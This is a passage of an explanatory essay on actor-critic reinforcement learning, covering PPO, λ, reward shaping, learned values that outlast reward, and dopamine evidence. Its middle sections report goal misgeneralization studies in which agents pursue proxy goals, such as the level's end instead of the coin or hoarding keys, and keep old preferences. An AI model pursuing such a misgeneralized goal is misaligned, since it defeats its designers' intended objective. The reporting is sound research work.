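min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â)

where "clip" means that a ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε counts as the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, an action that had a probability of 0.5 and a positive advantage brings no further gain once its probability passes 0.6. If the advantage is negative, there is no further gain below 0.4. Taking the minimum means that the limit does not apply when the ratio has moved in the wrong direction, so the algorithm can still correct it.

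On seven simulated robot tasks, PPO with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result on each task scores 1. The same method without clipping averaged −0.39, mainly because of one task on which it did much worse than a random policy.

Clipping limits the size of a policy change but doesn't alter its direction. If λ is 0 and the probability of choosing the storeroom door starts at 0.5, the limit is 0.6 after one batch and 0.72 after the next. The delay may still help, because the critic is also learning. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) attributes PPO's advantage over simpler methods largely to better value estimates, and clipping contributes by slowing the policy's changes while the value network improves.

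### How agents set λ

In their 2015 experiments, Schulman and colleagues found that λ between 0.92 and 0.99 worked best for balancing a pole on a cart, and between 0.96 and 0.99 for teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk. They reported that λ = 0 led to "excessive bias and poor performance". All the experiments in the 2017 PPO paper used 0.95, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes that value as a common default in language-model training. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), a large comparison of design choices, recommends 0.9.

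The gain over λ = 1 can be small. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017), agents with λ = 0.97 learned faster at first, but those with λ = 1 also did well in the end. When Schulman, Moritz and colleagues trained a simulated robot to stand up, λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 gave roughly the same results, and both were better than having no value function. On that task, the critic seems to have helped mostly as a baseline.

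A λ of 0.95 is effectively close to 1 in the storeroom example, but not over longer delays. When a reward comes k steps after the immediate reward, a fraction λᵏ of its credit reaches the action directly, and the rest has to come through the critic's values. At λ = 0.95, the direct share falls to half after about 14 steps and to 0.6% after 100. In a task with hundreds of steps, an agent with this standard setting therefore learns about distant rewards almost entirely by conditioned reinforcement.

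Errors can build up in the same way. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit on how far the critic's errors can bias the actor. The main factor in this limit is the total weight on the later values, γ(1 − λ)(1 + γλ + (γλ)² + …), which is zero at λ = 1. With the settings from the 2017 paper, γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, this weight is about 0.83 for a long task. If the second door led to a row of twenty storerooms, each wrongly valued at 0.9, the advantage of entering would be about 0.03 at these settings, compared with −0.46 for a single storeroom.

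The critic's errors are often large. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) compared the predictions of trained agents' value networks with the returns those agents obtained. On a simulated walking task, the networks fitted their training targets closely but were wrong about the true values by around 50%. The targets included the network's own earlier estimates, so fitting them well did not guarantee accuracy.

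Agents without a value network earned almost ten times less reward, although the network had reduced the noise in the updates only slightly. Ilyas and colleagues call noise reduction the "sole purpose" of the value function, which makes the size of the effect hard to explain. If λ was below 1 in these agents, as is usual, removing the network also removed conditioned reinforcement, which may explain part of the drop in reward.

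### Having a critic and using conditioned reinforcement

Even with λ = 1, the critic is a pure baseline only if each rollout runs to the end of the episode. PPO often collects experience in segments of fixed length, such as 128 steps for Atari games, and uses the critic's value of the last state in place of the rewards that would have followed. If a segment stopped just as the agent entered the storeroom, the advantage of entering would be 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.31 at every λ, including 1.

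How the critic learns is separate from how the actor uses it. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues trained their critic on complete returns, without bootstrapping. If its values were stored in a table with a separate entry for each state, such a critic would not show second-order conditioning, because a cue followed by another cue but never by food would always have a return of zero. Its values could still reinforce the actor's choices at any λ below 1. Conversely, a critic that learns by bootstrapping reinforces nothing if the actor uses it only as a baseline.

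Sutton and Barto reserve the term "actor-critic" for methods that bootstrap, which excludes REINFORCE with a learned baseline. Deep-learning researchers tend to use "critic" more loosely. Su and colleagues, for instance, use it for the value network at every setting of λ, so a reader cannot tell from the word alone whether an agent uses conditioned reinforcement. An agent can also use conditioned reinforcement without a separate actor and critic, as Q-learning does.

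How much conditioned reinforcement shapes an agent's behaviour depends on how much weight the values of later states have in the update for earlier actions. If those values do not enter the update, removing the critic makes learning noisier but does not remove any conditioned reinforcement.

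## Whether learned values can outlast the reward that produced them

A critic learns its values from reward, but the reward may later stop. People sometimes keep wanting a thing after it stops bringing whatever first made them want it. Such a motive is called functionally autonomous, and Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, argued that adult motives normally develop this way. Whether a critic's learned values can also outlast their reward depends mainly on whether the agent keeps learning, and from what experience.

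### Motives without their original reward

Allport took many of his examples from everyday life. A man goes to sea to earn a living, becomes a wealthy banker, and still craves the sea. A miser who learned thrift in poverty keeps hoarding after the need has passed. A good workman can't bring himself to do a careless job, even when careful work loses him money. Allport described the remaining link between such a motive and its origin as "historical, not functional".

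He accepted that simple conditioning does not work like this, since a dog soon stops salivating to a bell if food no longer follows it. He pointed instead to phobias that last for life after a single accident, and to experiments on rats. Rats that had learned a habit while hungry often performed it when full, and rats that had learned a long path kept using it for a time after learning a shorter one.

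Habit could explain both results, but Allport meant more than habit by a motive. The psychologist William McDougall had objected that walking and dressing do not become drives, however well people learn them. Allport agreed about mastered skills, but replied that only skills still being learned drive behaviour. He also held that a motive, once aroused, overcomes obstacles. An agent with functional autonomy should therefore find new routes to its old goal instead of repeating old movements.

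With people, it is hard to be sure that the original reward was the only one. The banker may have found excitement at sea as well as wages. In an algorithm, the designer sets the reward, so an experimenter can remove it and know it is gone.

### How values fall when reward stops

A value function stored in a table does not show functional autonomy if learning continues. An example is the chain of three states with the final reward of 1 removed after the critic has fully learned the chain. The agent keeps taking the forward action, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a critic learning rate of 0.5.

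| Runs without reward | V(S1) | V(S2) | V(S3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.675 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.709 | 0.45 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.557 | 0.281 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 0.405 | 0.169 | 0.031 |

The first run without reward produces an error of −1 at the last step and no error before it. The loss of value then moves back one state per run, so S1 keeps its full value for two runs. Each error is equal and opposite to the corresponding error during learning, so under the simple actor rule H ← H + βδ, the actor's preferences also return to their starting values.

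### Why a fixed bonus need not change the goal

Extinction requires the critic to keep learning, but a result about reward shaping applies even to a fixed value function. Shaping means adding rewards to guide an agent through a task, and it can go wrong. In the slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes an experiment in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle received a reward for riding towards a goal but no penalty for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

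Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a bonus cannot change the best policy if it has the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ, called the potential, is any fixed function of the state. If Φ is a value function, this is the change in value that Barto identified with secondary reinforcement. The theorem therefore covers an agent that keeps an outdated value function for ever and receives every rise in it as a reward.

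Adding up the discounted bonuses over a rollout of T steps shows why:

[γΦ(S₁) − Φ(S₀)] + γ[γΦ(S₂) − Φ(S₁)] + γ²[γΦ(S₃) − Φ(S₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(S_T) − Φ(S₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once, a step later, with a minus sign, so it cancels. Only −Φ(S₀) remains if the final state has a potential of zero, or if the task never ends, since γᵀ then shrinks to zero. This remainder depends on the starting state and not on the agent's actions, so the bonus changes the expected return of every policy from that state by the same amount. The best policy therefore stays the best, and near-optimal policies stay near-optimal.

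Suppose that S1 has a potential of 0.81 and S2 a potential of 0.9, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent steps from S1 to S2 and back. The first step earns a bonus of 0 and the second −0.171, which is −0.154 after discounting. The general formula gives the same total, 0.9² × 0.81 − 0.81 = −0.154, so the agent cannot profit by circling. It does not lose over the whole rollout either. Without the loop, the bonuses from S1 onward add up to −0.81. The loop delays them by two steps, which discounts them to −0.656, and adding the loop's own −0.154 brings the total back to −0.81.

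Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus without this form changes the best policy in some tasks.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that such a bonus is equivalent to a change in the agent's initial value estimates. He compared two Q-learning agents with the same experiences. One receives the bonus, and the other receives no bonus but starts with Φ(s) added to its estimate for every action in state s. The added potentials contribute γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the second agent's error, just as the bonus does to the first agent's, so both agents make identical updates. They also choose actions with the same probabilities if their choices depend only on differences between action values, because Φ(s) shifts the value of every action in a state equally.

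An outdated value function is therefore like a poor first guess about a new task, and it can make learning much slower. Wiewiora notes that if the initial values are too low, the time an agent needs to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. But if the agent stores a separate value for each state-action pair and explores enough, the initial values do not affect which actions it finally prefers.

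Dayan (2022), in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, uses the theorem to explain why animals take immediate pleasure in taste. Digestion reveals a food's worth long after the animal has eaten it. Dayan proposes that pleasure, or "liking", acts as a potential that supplies an early estimate of that worth, while "wanting", the food's pull on behaviour, comes to depend on nutrition.

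In one of Dayan's simulations, a very sweet flavour has a potential of 2 but no nutritional value. Its learned value rises quickly and then falls to zero, although the flavour stays just as sweet. This happens because the potential must return to zero after digestion, and the resulting negative error gradually passes back and cancels the early gain. Dayan compares liking to a loan. The simulation shows that a signal can stay permanently attractive without permanently motivating behaviour. To Dayan's knowledge, nobody had tested this in an experiment, so the result is a prediction.

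Dayan's account requires that the potential not keep changing during learning and that the animal continue to sample the food. An animal that falls ill after eating a harmless food may come to dislike the food and never eat enough of it to find out that something else caused the illness.

### When old preferences survive

The simplest reason learned values outlast their reward in ordinary use is that learning has stopped. Engineers often fix a network's weights when they deploy it, so neither its values nor its policy can change. A Q-learning agent then keeps choosing actions using its old values. A PPO agent does not use its critic to choose actions, so any preference that still affects its behaviour must be in the policy.

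If learning continues, a table-based critic corrects only the values of states that the agent visits. The agent seeks out states it overvalues, and those visits correct the error, but it avoids states it undervalues, so their values stay too low. Acquired fears should therefore last longer than acquired wants, which fits Allport's examples of phobias. A want can also last if its object stops appearing, because the agent then has no experience that would lower the object's value.

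*Behavioral Cloning Outperforms Entropy-Regularized RL* (2026) describes a policy trained to choose drug doses for a simulated tumour by combining imitation of a successful teacher with an actor-critic method. The policy collapsed into giving a low dose from the first step, which controlled the tumour without curing it. In 96% of states along the teacher's route to a cure, the critic rated the collapsed policy's dose above the teacher's. The agent no longer followed that route, so it was not collecting new experience there. The actor learns to choose what the critic rates highly, so their agreement does not show whether the actor or the critic went wrong first.

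A critic's estimates can also become outdated when the policy changes faster than the critic learns. According to *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2025), the benefit of reusing a critic over several policy updates depends on how well its estimates carry over to similar policies. In language-model training, *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) links how an ordinary critic weakens to how far the model has moved from its starting point. On unfamiliar competition mathematics, a critic that generates text had less than half the squared error of the ordinary one.

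The shaping theorem applies to an agent that maximizes the sum of rewards and bonuses over a whole rollout, where the old values cancel. At λ = 0, the actor credits each action only with the next TD error, so the old values do not cancel and a stale critic can still bias the actor. If the critic in the storeroom example stopped learning, this actor would keep favouring the storeroom indefinitely.

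A preference can persist in the policy even after the critic has stopped predicting the reward. Suppose an agent chooses one of two actions 99% of the time because it used to bring a reward, and now neither action brings anything. At first the critic still predicts reward, so both actions produce the same negative error. In a policy-gradient method, an error that is the same for every action acts like a baseline and doesn't change the policy on average. The critic's value falls to zero, but on average the agent still chooses the old action 99% of the time.

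If the old action also carries a penalty of 0.1, the policy changes, but slowly, because the agent rarely tries the alternative. With one adjustable preference for each action, an accurate baseline and an actor learning rate of 0.1, the probability of the old action takes about 5,400 choices to fall to 50%. A critic with a learning rate of 0.5 unlearns the reward in about ten choices. The simple actor rule in the chain behaves differently because it lowers the preference for whichever action the agent takes, without the correction that cancels an error shared equally by all actions.

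Wiewiora's proof assumes that the agent stores its values in a table, and he left the study of agents with a more limited representation of states to later research. A neural network uses the same weights for many states, so it can give a high value to a state that only looks like one where the agent found reward.

### What the CoinRun agent had learned to value

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) compares what an actor and its critic learned. Its experiments include CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, then tested them with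 the coin in random places.

The agents generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. They still avoided enemies and obstacles, so they had kept their skills but were using them to reach the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. Such flexible behaviour meets Allport's requirement that a motive be more than a habit. However, the reward was still available for reaching the coin. The agents had never needed to distinguish the coin from the end of the level during training.

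To find out what affected the critic's value estimates, the researchers averaged them over 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage.

They then made the end wall permeable. In a typical run, the critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had usually been during training. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right, whereas an agent seeking the highest value would have stayed near the wall or come back. The actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value being at the wall, although they shared a convolutional network.

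The critic's values therefore did not guide the agent during the test, but they may have done so during training. Langosco and colleagues used λ = 0.95, and at that setting most of the credit for a move made long before the agent reaches the coin comes through the critic's values for later states. The actor could therefore have learned to move right through conditioned reinforcement from the critic. Testing this would require training a comparable agent without using later values in the actor's update, and the paper has no such comparison.

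Another of their experiments is closer to an acquired drive, because the agent came to seek something that had been useful only as a means to reward. The agent moved through a maze with keys and chests, where each key opened one chest and only opening chests brought reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The critic would have been correct to assign keys a high value in training, but the researchers did not report its estimates for this task.

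More varied training reduced the problem. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, reports a replication in which varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in a level.

### Later experiments on misplaced goals

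A small share of corrective levels, in which pursuing the wrong goal earns the agent less reward, does not always prevent it from learning that goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied this share while training PPO agents in three kinds of maze, including one with keys and chests. In two of the three, ordinary training produced agents that pursued the wrong goal until the share reached about 10%. Their theoretical explanation is that when such levels are rare, a policy that pursues the wrong goal loses very little reward on average, so training may settle on it.

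Their remedy was to train more often on levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible return. In a maze where the cheese was usually in one corner, the agent learned the right goal even when only 1% of the original levels were corrective. But in a task with keys and chests, one version of the method did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best possible return badly. These experiments show how the choice of training levels affects the goal the agent learns, but not whether the critic or the actor is responsible.

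*WCM* (2026) tests the critic's influence more directly, using robot-control models that take images and written instructions. With a critic like PPO's, performance in unfamiliar conditions first improved and then declined as training continued. When the researchers fixed every value at zero, the models performed better in unfamiliar conditions for a comparable level of success in familiar ones. The researchers suggest that the critic may have contributed to overfitting. However, fixing the values at zero removes the baseline as well as any conditioned reinforcement, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. A decline in performance also does not show that a robot has acquired a different goal, because it may only have lost skill.

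The closest counterpart to Allport's sailor is an agent that keeps training after its first goal is gone. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents to reach an object of one colour and shape, such as a red cross, in randomly generated mazes. After 3 million steps, they trained copies of each agent for another 3 million on a new goal. They then placed the agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one each agent reached first, running 100 attempts for each of 276 pairs.

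The agents still favoured the colours and shapes of their first goal, even when the second goal had neither. A statistical model that used an agent's whole training history correctly predicted which object the agent would favour in 88% of cases, excluding near-ties. Accuracy was 77% for a model that used only the last stage, and 87% for one that used both stages but ignored their order.

In Brown and Young's model, an object's worth is the worth of its colour plus the worth of its shape. Training raises the worth of the current goal's features until their total reaches a fixed level. Suppose that level is 2 and the features do not affect one another. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a worth of 1 each. If the next goal is a black ring, "black" and "ring" also rise to 1, while "red" and "cross" stay at 1.

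If the next goal is a red ring instead, "red" is already worth 1, so training adds only 0.5 to each feature, raising "red" to 1.5 and "ring" to 0.5. The old red cross is now worth 2.5 and the current goal only 2, so the agent should prefer an object that no longer brings reward. As this predicts, Brown and Young observed that features shared by both goals gained strength and limited the value of the new feature.

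In these examples the old preference survives because the old goal never appears in the new mazes. When a maze does contain an unrewarded object, a term in the model lowers the object's worth more strongly the more often the agent chooses it, much as in extinction. Allport's banker may likewise keep his old preference because he no longer goes on voyages that could change his mind.

Brown and Young trained each agent only once, used a single network design, and inferred worth from the agents' choices without examining the critics' estimates. Their model describes only how a policy changes under reward, with no critic, so such preferences might persist even in an algorithm that learns no values.

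## Evidence for and against a critic in the brain

If animals learn from changes in predicted value, something in their brains should carry a signal like the TD error. The leading candidate is dopamine, a chemical messenger. Many of the neurons that release it lie in two midbrain regions, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. Their fibres spread through the striatum, which takes input from the cortex and helps to select actions. According to the dopamine prediction-error hypothesis, each brief burst or pause in the firing of these neurons is a TD error. In this account, the same error trains a critic in the lower (ventral) striatum by correcting value estimates and an actor in the upper (dorsal) striatum by correcting action tendencies.

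On this hypothesis, the click taught Skinner's rats to press the lever because it set off a burst of dopamine just after the press. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* (2023) describes how this could work. When an unexpected reward releases dopamine in the striatum, the dopamine strengthens connections from the cortex that were active immediately before. The same situation will then trigger the same action more readily.

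### A response that moves from reward to cue

Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague set out the evidence for the hypothesis in 1997. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) credits them with showing that dopamine neurons' firing reflects the difference between expected and actual value. Their animals received juice for pressing a lever when a small light came on. According to *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning* (2005), the neurons in experiments of this kind at first respond strongly to the unexpected reward. With training, the response moves to the earliest cue that predicts the reward. If the reward then fails to come, firing drops when it was due.

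In the three-state chain, the errors at the reward follow the same pattern, both during learning and when the reward stops. The chain can also reproduce the lasting response to the cue. If the animal cannot tell when the next trial will begin, it enters S1 from a state with a value near zero, so entering S1 continues to produce an error of 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729.

According to *Updating dopamine reward signals* (2013), the size of monkeys' dopamine responses also closely followed the TD error during a task with several steps, in which the expected sum of future rewards peaked midway through.

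Dopamine signals negative errors less well than positive ones. Dopamine neurons fire slowly even at rest, so their firing rate can't fall far when something is much worse than expected. Potjans, Diesmann and Morrison (2011), in *An Imperfect Dopaminergic Error Signal Can Drive Temporal-Difference Learning*, built an actor-critic from simulated neurons with realistic firing rates. It learned to find a rare reward in a grid as fast as the ordinary algorithm. It learned more slowly than that algorithm on a task with both rewards and penalties, and failed completely on a task with only penalties. The 1983 pole-balancing program learned from penalties alone, so a brain that solves such problems probably has another system for punishment.

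### Silencing dopamine at the cue

Recordings cannot show whether the response to a cue is a prediction error or a prediction. The response might represent the change in value when the cue appears, as TD learning requires, or the cue's own value.

An experiment with sixteen rats distinguished between the two possibilities. The experimenters used a virus to make the rats' dopamine neurons produce a light-sensitive protein, so that a laser could silence those neurons for a few seconds. The rats first learned that a visual cue, A, predicted a reward. The experimenters then played one of two new sounds, C or D, before A, and gave no reward. On trials with C, they silenced the neurons for 2.5 seconds around the start of A. On trials with D, they applied the same light two to three minutes after A ended.

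This is second-order conditioning, like Pavlov's black square and metronome. When the experimenters later played each sound alone, the rats spent less time at the food port during C than during D (P = 0.03, one-sided). A second group of rats showed the same difference. Rats without the light-sensitive protein responded strongly to both sounds.

That result alone doesn't show whether the burst at A carries the error or V(A). The error when A appears is γV(A) − V(C), so removing either one would stop the rat learning about C. The experimenters also tested blocking, in which an established predictor prevents learning about a new one. They presented A together with a new sound, X, followed by reward, and again silenced the neurons at the start of A. The error at the reward is r − V(A). If the burst carried V(A), silencing it would make the reward surprising again, and the rats would learn about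 X.

The rats responded no more to X than to Y, another blocked sound, for which the light had come at a harmless time. They responded more to Z, a control sound paired with a cue that had not already predicted the reward. The burst at the cue therefore behaved like a prediction error.

This is the best causal evidence that the brain uses predictions to train earlier predictions, but it doesn't show what the predictions are about. Some of the same researchers argued in Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020), *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, that the errors need not concern stored value. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine release in rats also followed errors in predicting cues that had no connection with reward at the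 time. A critic's error may therefore be only one of many kinds of prediction error that dopamine carries.

### Human evidence for state values

To compute a prediction error, an actor-critic subtracts the value of the previous state, while Q-learning subtracts the value of the action taken there. These two values are usually close, so Colas, Pauli and colleagues (2017), in *Distinct prediction errors in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain*, designed a task to distinguish them. On some trials people chose between two actions, and on others they only watched one picture follow another. Both kinds of trial led to the same second set of pictures, and then to money or nothing. A state has a value even when there is no action to take, so the passive trials helped to isolate the critic's error.

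Colas and colleagues scanned 39 people and analysed the 35 whose choices responded to the outcomes. Among the 20 who learned the task well, activity in the substantia nigra followed the state-value error. The state-value and action-value errors both appeared in the striatum, but a direct comparison in the midbrain found no significant difference between them. The model that best fitted people's choices combined an actor-critic with Q-learning, but it was only marginally better than simple Q-learning. These results show signs of a critic's error in the human brain, but are weak evidence that an actor-critic controls choice.

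Walsh and Anderson (2011), in *Learning from delayed feedback*, asked whether people evaluate a state before they know the outcome. They recorded brain waves (EEG) from thirteen people who made two choices on each trial. The correct letter in the first pair led to a good cue half the time and a bad cue the other half, while the wrong letter always led to the bad cue. The correct second choice won 80% of the time after the good cue and 20% after the bad one.

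Bad news normally produces a negative voltage over the front and middle of the scalp about 200 to 300 milliseconds later. If the brain learns by TD, this response should follow a bad cue as well as a loss, whereas if it keeps both choices in memory and assigns credit only at the end, the response should follow only a loss. Walsh and Anderson illustrate the TD prediction with a discount factor of about 0.8. The cues are then worth 0.64 and 0.16 at the time of the first choice, and the correct first letter is worth their average, 0.4. The good cue therefore produces a prediction error of 0.24 and the bad cue an error of −0.24.

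At the main electrode, the voltage was lower after bad cues (2.46 microvolts) than after good ones (3.40). The difference was clear only in the second half of each block, after people had time to learn the cues' values. The bad cue was also more common overall, which could also explain the difference, since brain waves respond to how often an event occurs.

Yet of the three kinds of learning model Walsh and Anderson compared, the actor-critic fitted the choices worst for twelve of the thirteen participants, and models that learn action values did better. The participants seem to have evaluated the intermediate state, but the experiment did not show that this evaluation trained their first choice.

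### Learning a policy directly from reward

An animal that receives food for an action usually comes to expect more from the action and to do it more often. A neuron that appears to represent the action's value might therefore represent only the animal's tendency to do it. *Value-free reinforcement learning* (Bennett, Niv and Langdon, 2021) proposes policy optimization as a minimal model of operant behaviour (behaviour that animals learn from its consequences). Such a model adjusts action tendencies directly from reward, as REINFORCE does, and stores no values. Its supporters argue that it explains most of the same findings as value-based models with fewer assumptions. It also avoids having to estimate how much each action is worth, which is often harder than finding out which of two actions is better.

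*Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (Coddington, Lindo and Dudman, 2023) tested this idea in thirsty mice. A drop of sweetened water arrived one second after the end of a half-second tone, whatever the mouse did. The mice still learned to collect the water faster by licking in advance and reacting sooner when it came.

Coddington and colleagues fitted two simple models with equal numbers of free parameters to the behaviour of nine mice. One learned values, and the other used a REINFORCE-type rule. The REINFORCE-type model fitted better, with a negative log-likelihood (a measure of misfit) lower by 252.6 ± 70.8 (P < 0.01).

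They then built a neural network that learned to control licking. Its performance error was the difference between how quickly the mouse collected the water and how quickly it could have expected to. The network estimated this expectation from its own output when the water arrived, so the policy supplied its own baseline and needed no separate critic. In this model, dopamine controls the size of each update and the performance error controls its direction.

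The mice whose own dopamine responded most to water in the first 100 trials ended up preparing less for it (r = −0.85) and collecting it more slowly. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the dopamine response is the error that drives learning, since a larger error should have produced more learning.

### Stimulating dopamine at natural levels

Coddington and colleagues next paired a flash of light with artificial stimulation of dopamine neurons. For ten mice, they matched the stimulation roughly to the response to an unexpected drop of water. After five daily sessions of about 150 trials, the flash itself produced no dopamine response. In seven other mice, which received stimulation about 5.5 times as large as the natural response, the flash did come to produce a dopamine response. TD learning predicts that value will pass back to the flash in both groups. It also predicts a dip in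 dopamine when the stimulation is left out, but this did not occur even in the second group.

A further experiment tested a case in which the theories predict opposite directions of learning. The researchers roughly doubled the dopamine response to water on certain trials. For one group of mice, they did this only when the mouse had licked in advance, and for another group only when it had not. If dopamine is a reward error or reinforces the preceding behaviour, the first group should have come to lick more. Instead, it licked less in advance than the second group (P = 0.002).

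A change in learning rate explains this. A mouse that licks in advance has little room to do better than expected, so its errors on those trials tend to be negative, and a higher learning rate reduces licking more. On trials without advance licking, the errors tend to be positive, so a higher rate promotes licking. If a typical error on trials with advance licking is −0.1, doubling the learning rate doubles the reduction in licking. If the stimulation instead added 0.3 to that error, it would become +0.2 and licking would increase.

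With a third group, the researchers used much stronger stimulation after anticipatory licking, and licking increased. Earlier experiments with strong stimulation may therefore have created an error signal that natural rewards do not produce. This would not explain all the earlier evidence, because *Optogenetic Mimicry of the Transient Activation of Dopamine Neurons by Natural Reward* (2012) reports that brief stimulation resembling a natural response was enough to reinforce an action. A higher learning rate might also reinforce an action if the animal's errors were positive.

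The groups were small, with five and six mice in the main comparison. The water came only a second and a half after the tone began, well within the range of Hull's fading trace. A learner can bridge a delay that short without conditioned reinforcement, so the better fit of policy learning here is only weak evidence about how mice learn long sequences. Coddington and colleagues don't rule out value learning either. They suggest that the brain may run it alongside policy learning, much as the Go program AlphaGo combined a policy network with a value network.

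### A dopamine signal for repeated actions

Some dopamine neurons respond to movement more than to reward. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) studied their effects in the tail (rear) of the striatum. Mice heard a burst of high or low tones and went to a port on the left or right for water. Dopamine in this region rose when the mice moved towards the side opposite the recording site, and hardly responded to the sound or the water.

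The researchers interpret this as an action prediction error, which is larger when the animal takes an action that the situation did not predict. If a sound predicts a right turn with probability 0.5, turning right gives an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Once practice raises the probability to 0.9, the same turn gives an error of 0.1. Consistent with this interpretation, the response shrank during learning and grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound. Giving more or less water than usual did not change the response. Stimulating dopamine in the tail during a choice made mice more likely to choose the same side on later trials with similar sounds.

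This signal is "value-free" in a stronger sense than the learning rule of Bennett and colleagues because it does not depend on reward at all, so it cannot replace a critic. In Greenstreet and colleagues' simulations, a learner with only this signal kept choosing at random, since it simply strengthened whatever it had already done. In their full model, an actor and a critic first learn the task from reward. The repetition system then speeds up learning and gradually takes over.

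The mice followed the same course. Silencing neurons in the tail of the striatum had no significant effect early in training, and the effects began to grow consistently once the mice were choosing correctly more than 65% of the time. The result supports theories in which habits run without values, although a critic helped to form these habits.

### Looking backwards from the reward

Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, challenge the TD account more broadly. They propose that animals work backwards from a reward to find its likely cause. Suppose a tone comes before every reward, but only one tone in four is followed by a reward. The probability that a reward follows a tone is then 0.25, while the probability that a tone came before a given reward is 1. An animal that also knows how often each event occurs can calculate the first probability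 from the second. It can then do most of its learning when a reward arrives, without updating a value at every moment in between.

Jeong and colleagues ran eight tests to distinguish this account from TD learning. They report that the results in every animal fitted their account and challenged the TD account. If they are right, a cue's dopamine response reflects a learned causal association, and the response's shift from reward to cue is not evidence of a critic.

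Supporters of TD learning rely heavily on the timing of dopamine responses. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* (2024) notes that when a reward comes late, dopamine neurons pause at the expected time and fire when it arrives. In some tasks, small responses also move back step by step from the reward towards the cue, as the errors do in the three-state chain. Starkweather and Uchida, in *Dopamine signals as temporal difference errors*, add that an animal is often unsure which state it is in. They cite evidence that dopamine neurons then compute errors from a "belief state", a set of probabilities over the possible states. Belief states make the theory more realistic but harder to refute, because a theorist can often explain an unexpected response by assuming a different set of states.

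### Observations that separate the theories

In response to value-free models, Fox and Loewenstein (2025) argue in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* that REINFORCE does use values, though only for learning. The return that follows an action is a one-sample estimate of the action's value. The learner discards this estimate, which they call "volatile", after the update. They also attribute part of the confusion to experiments in which any reward for a choice comes immediately. Value and expected reward are the same in those tasks, so a policy learner appears to need only the reward.

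Their point about experiments is important, but an observed return, unlike a learned value, is unknown until the reward has come, so it cannot provide reinforcement before then. A learner without stored values has to keep a record of its actions until the outcome. People may have a way to do this. *Neural mechanisms of credit assignment for delayed outcomes during contingent learning* (2025) reports that the human lateral orbitofrontal cortex and hippocampus represent the choice that caused an outcome when the outcome comes after a long delay, even with other decisions in between.

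Firing that resembles a TD error is weak evidence for a critic, because Coddington and colleagues' network also produced larger dopamine responses to unexpected rewards than to expected ones without computing a reward prediction error. Second-order conditioning is more informative. No reward ever followed sound D in the silencing experiment, so rats that learned only from returns would not have learned to respond to it. They did respond, which favours the view that a learned prediction can itself drive learning. But the rats already went to the food port when they saw A, and may have linked D to that movement instead of to A's value.

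An experiment closer to Skinner's would remove this ambiguity. A rat would learn a new action whose only consequence was a cue for food. The experimenter would silence or gently stimulate dopamine as the cue appeared. If the actor-critic hypothesis is correct, silencing dopamine should prevent the rat from learning the action, and stimulating it should strengthen the action. If dopamine only sets the learning rate, stimulation should weaken the action whenever the error is negative.

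The silencing and stimulation experiments do not directly contradict each other, because one manipulated dopamine at a cue and the main test in the other manipulated it at the reward. Together with the human data, they make it likely that brains store some predictions of reward, but they do not settle whether those predictions train actions through dopamine. Coddington and colleagues adapted their learning rule from machine learning, but their case for learning without a critic rests on the behavior and dopamine responses of mice.

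## Cached values, cached policies and planning

A rat that presses a lever for food may be acting on a stored value, a stored tendency to press, or a prediction of the outcome. All three produce the same behaviour as long as nothing changes, so experimenters test for planning by changing what the outcome is worth and observing what the animal does next.

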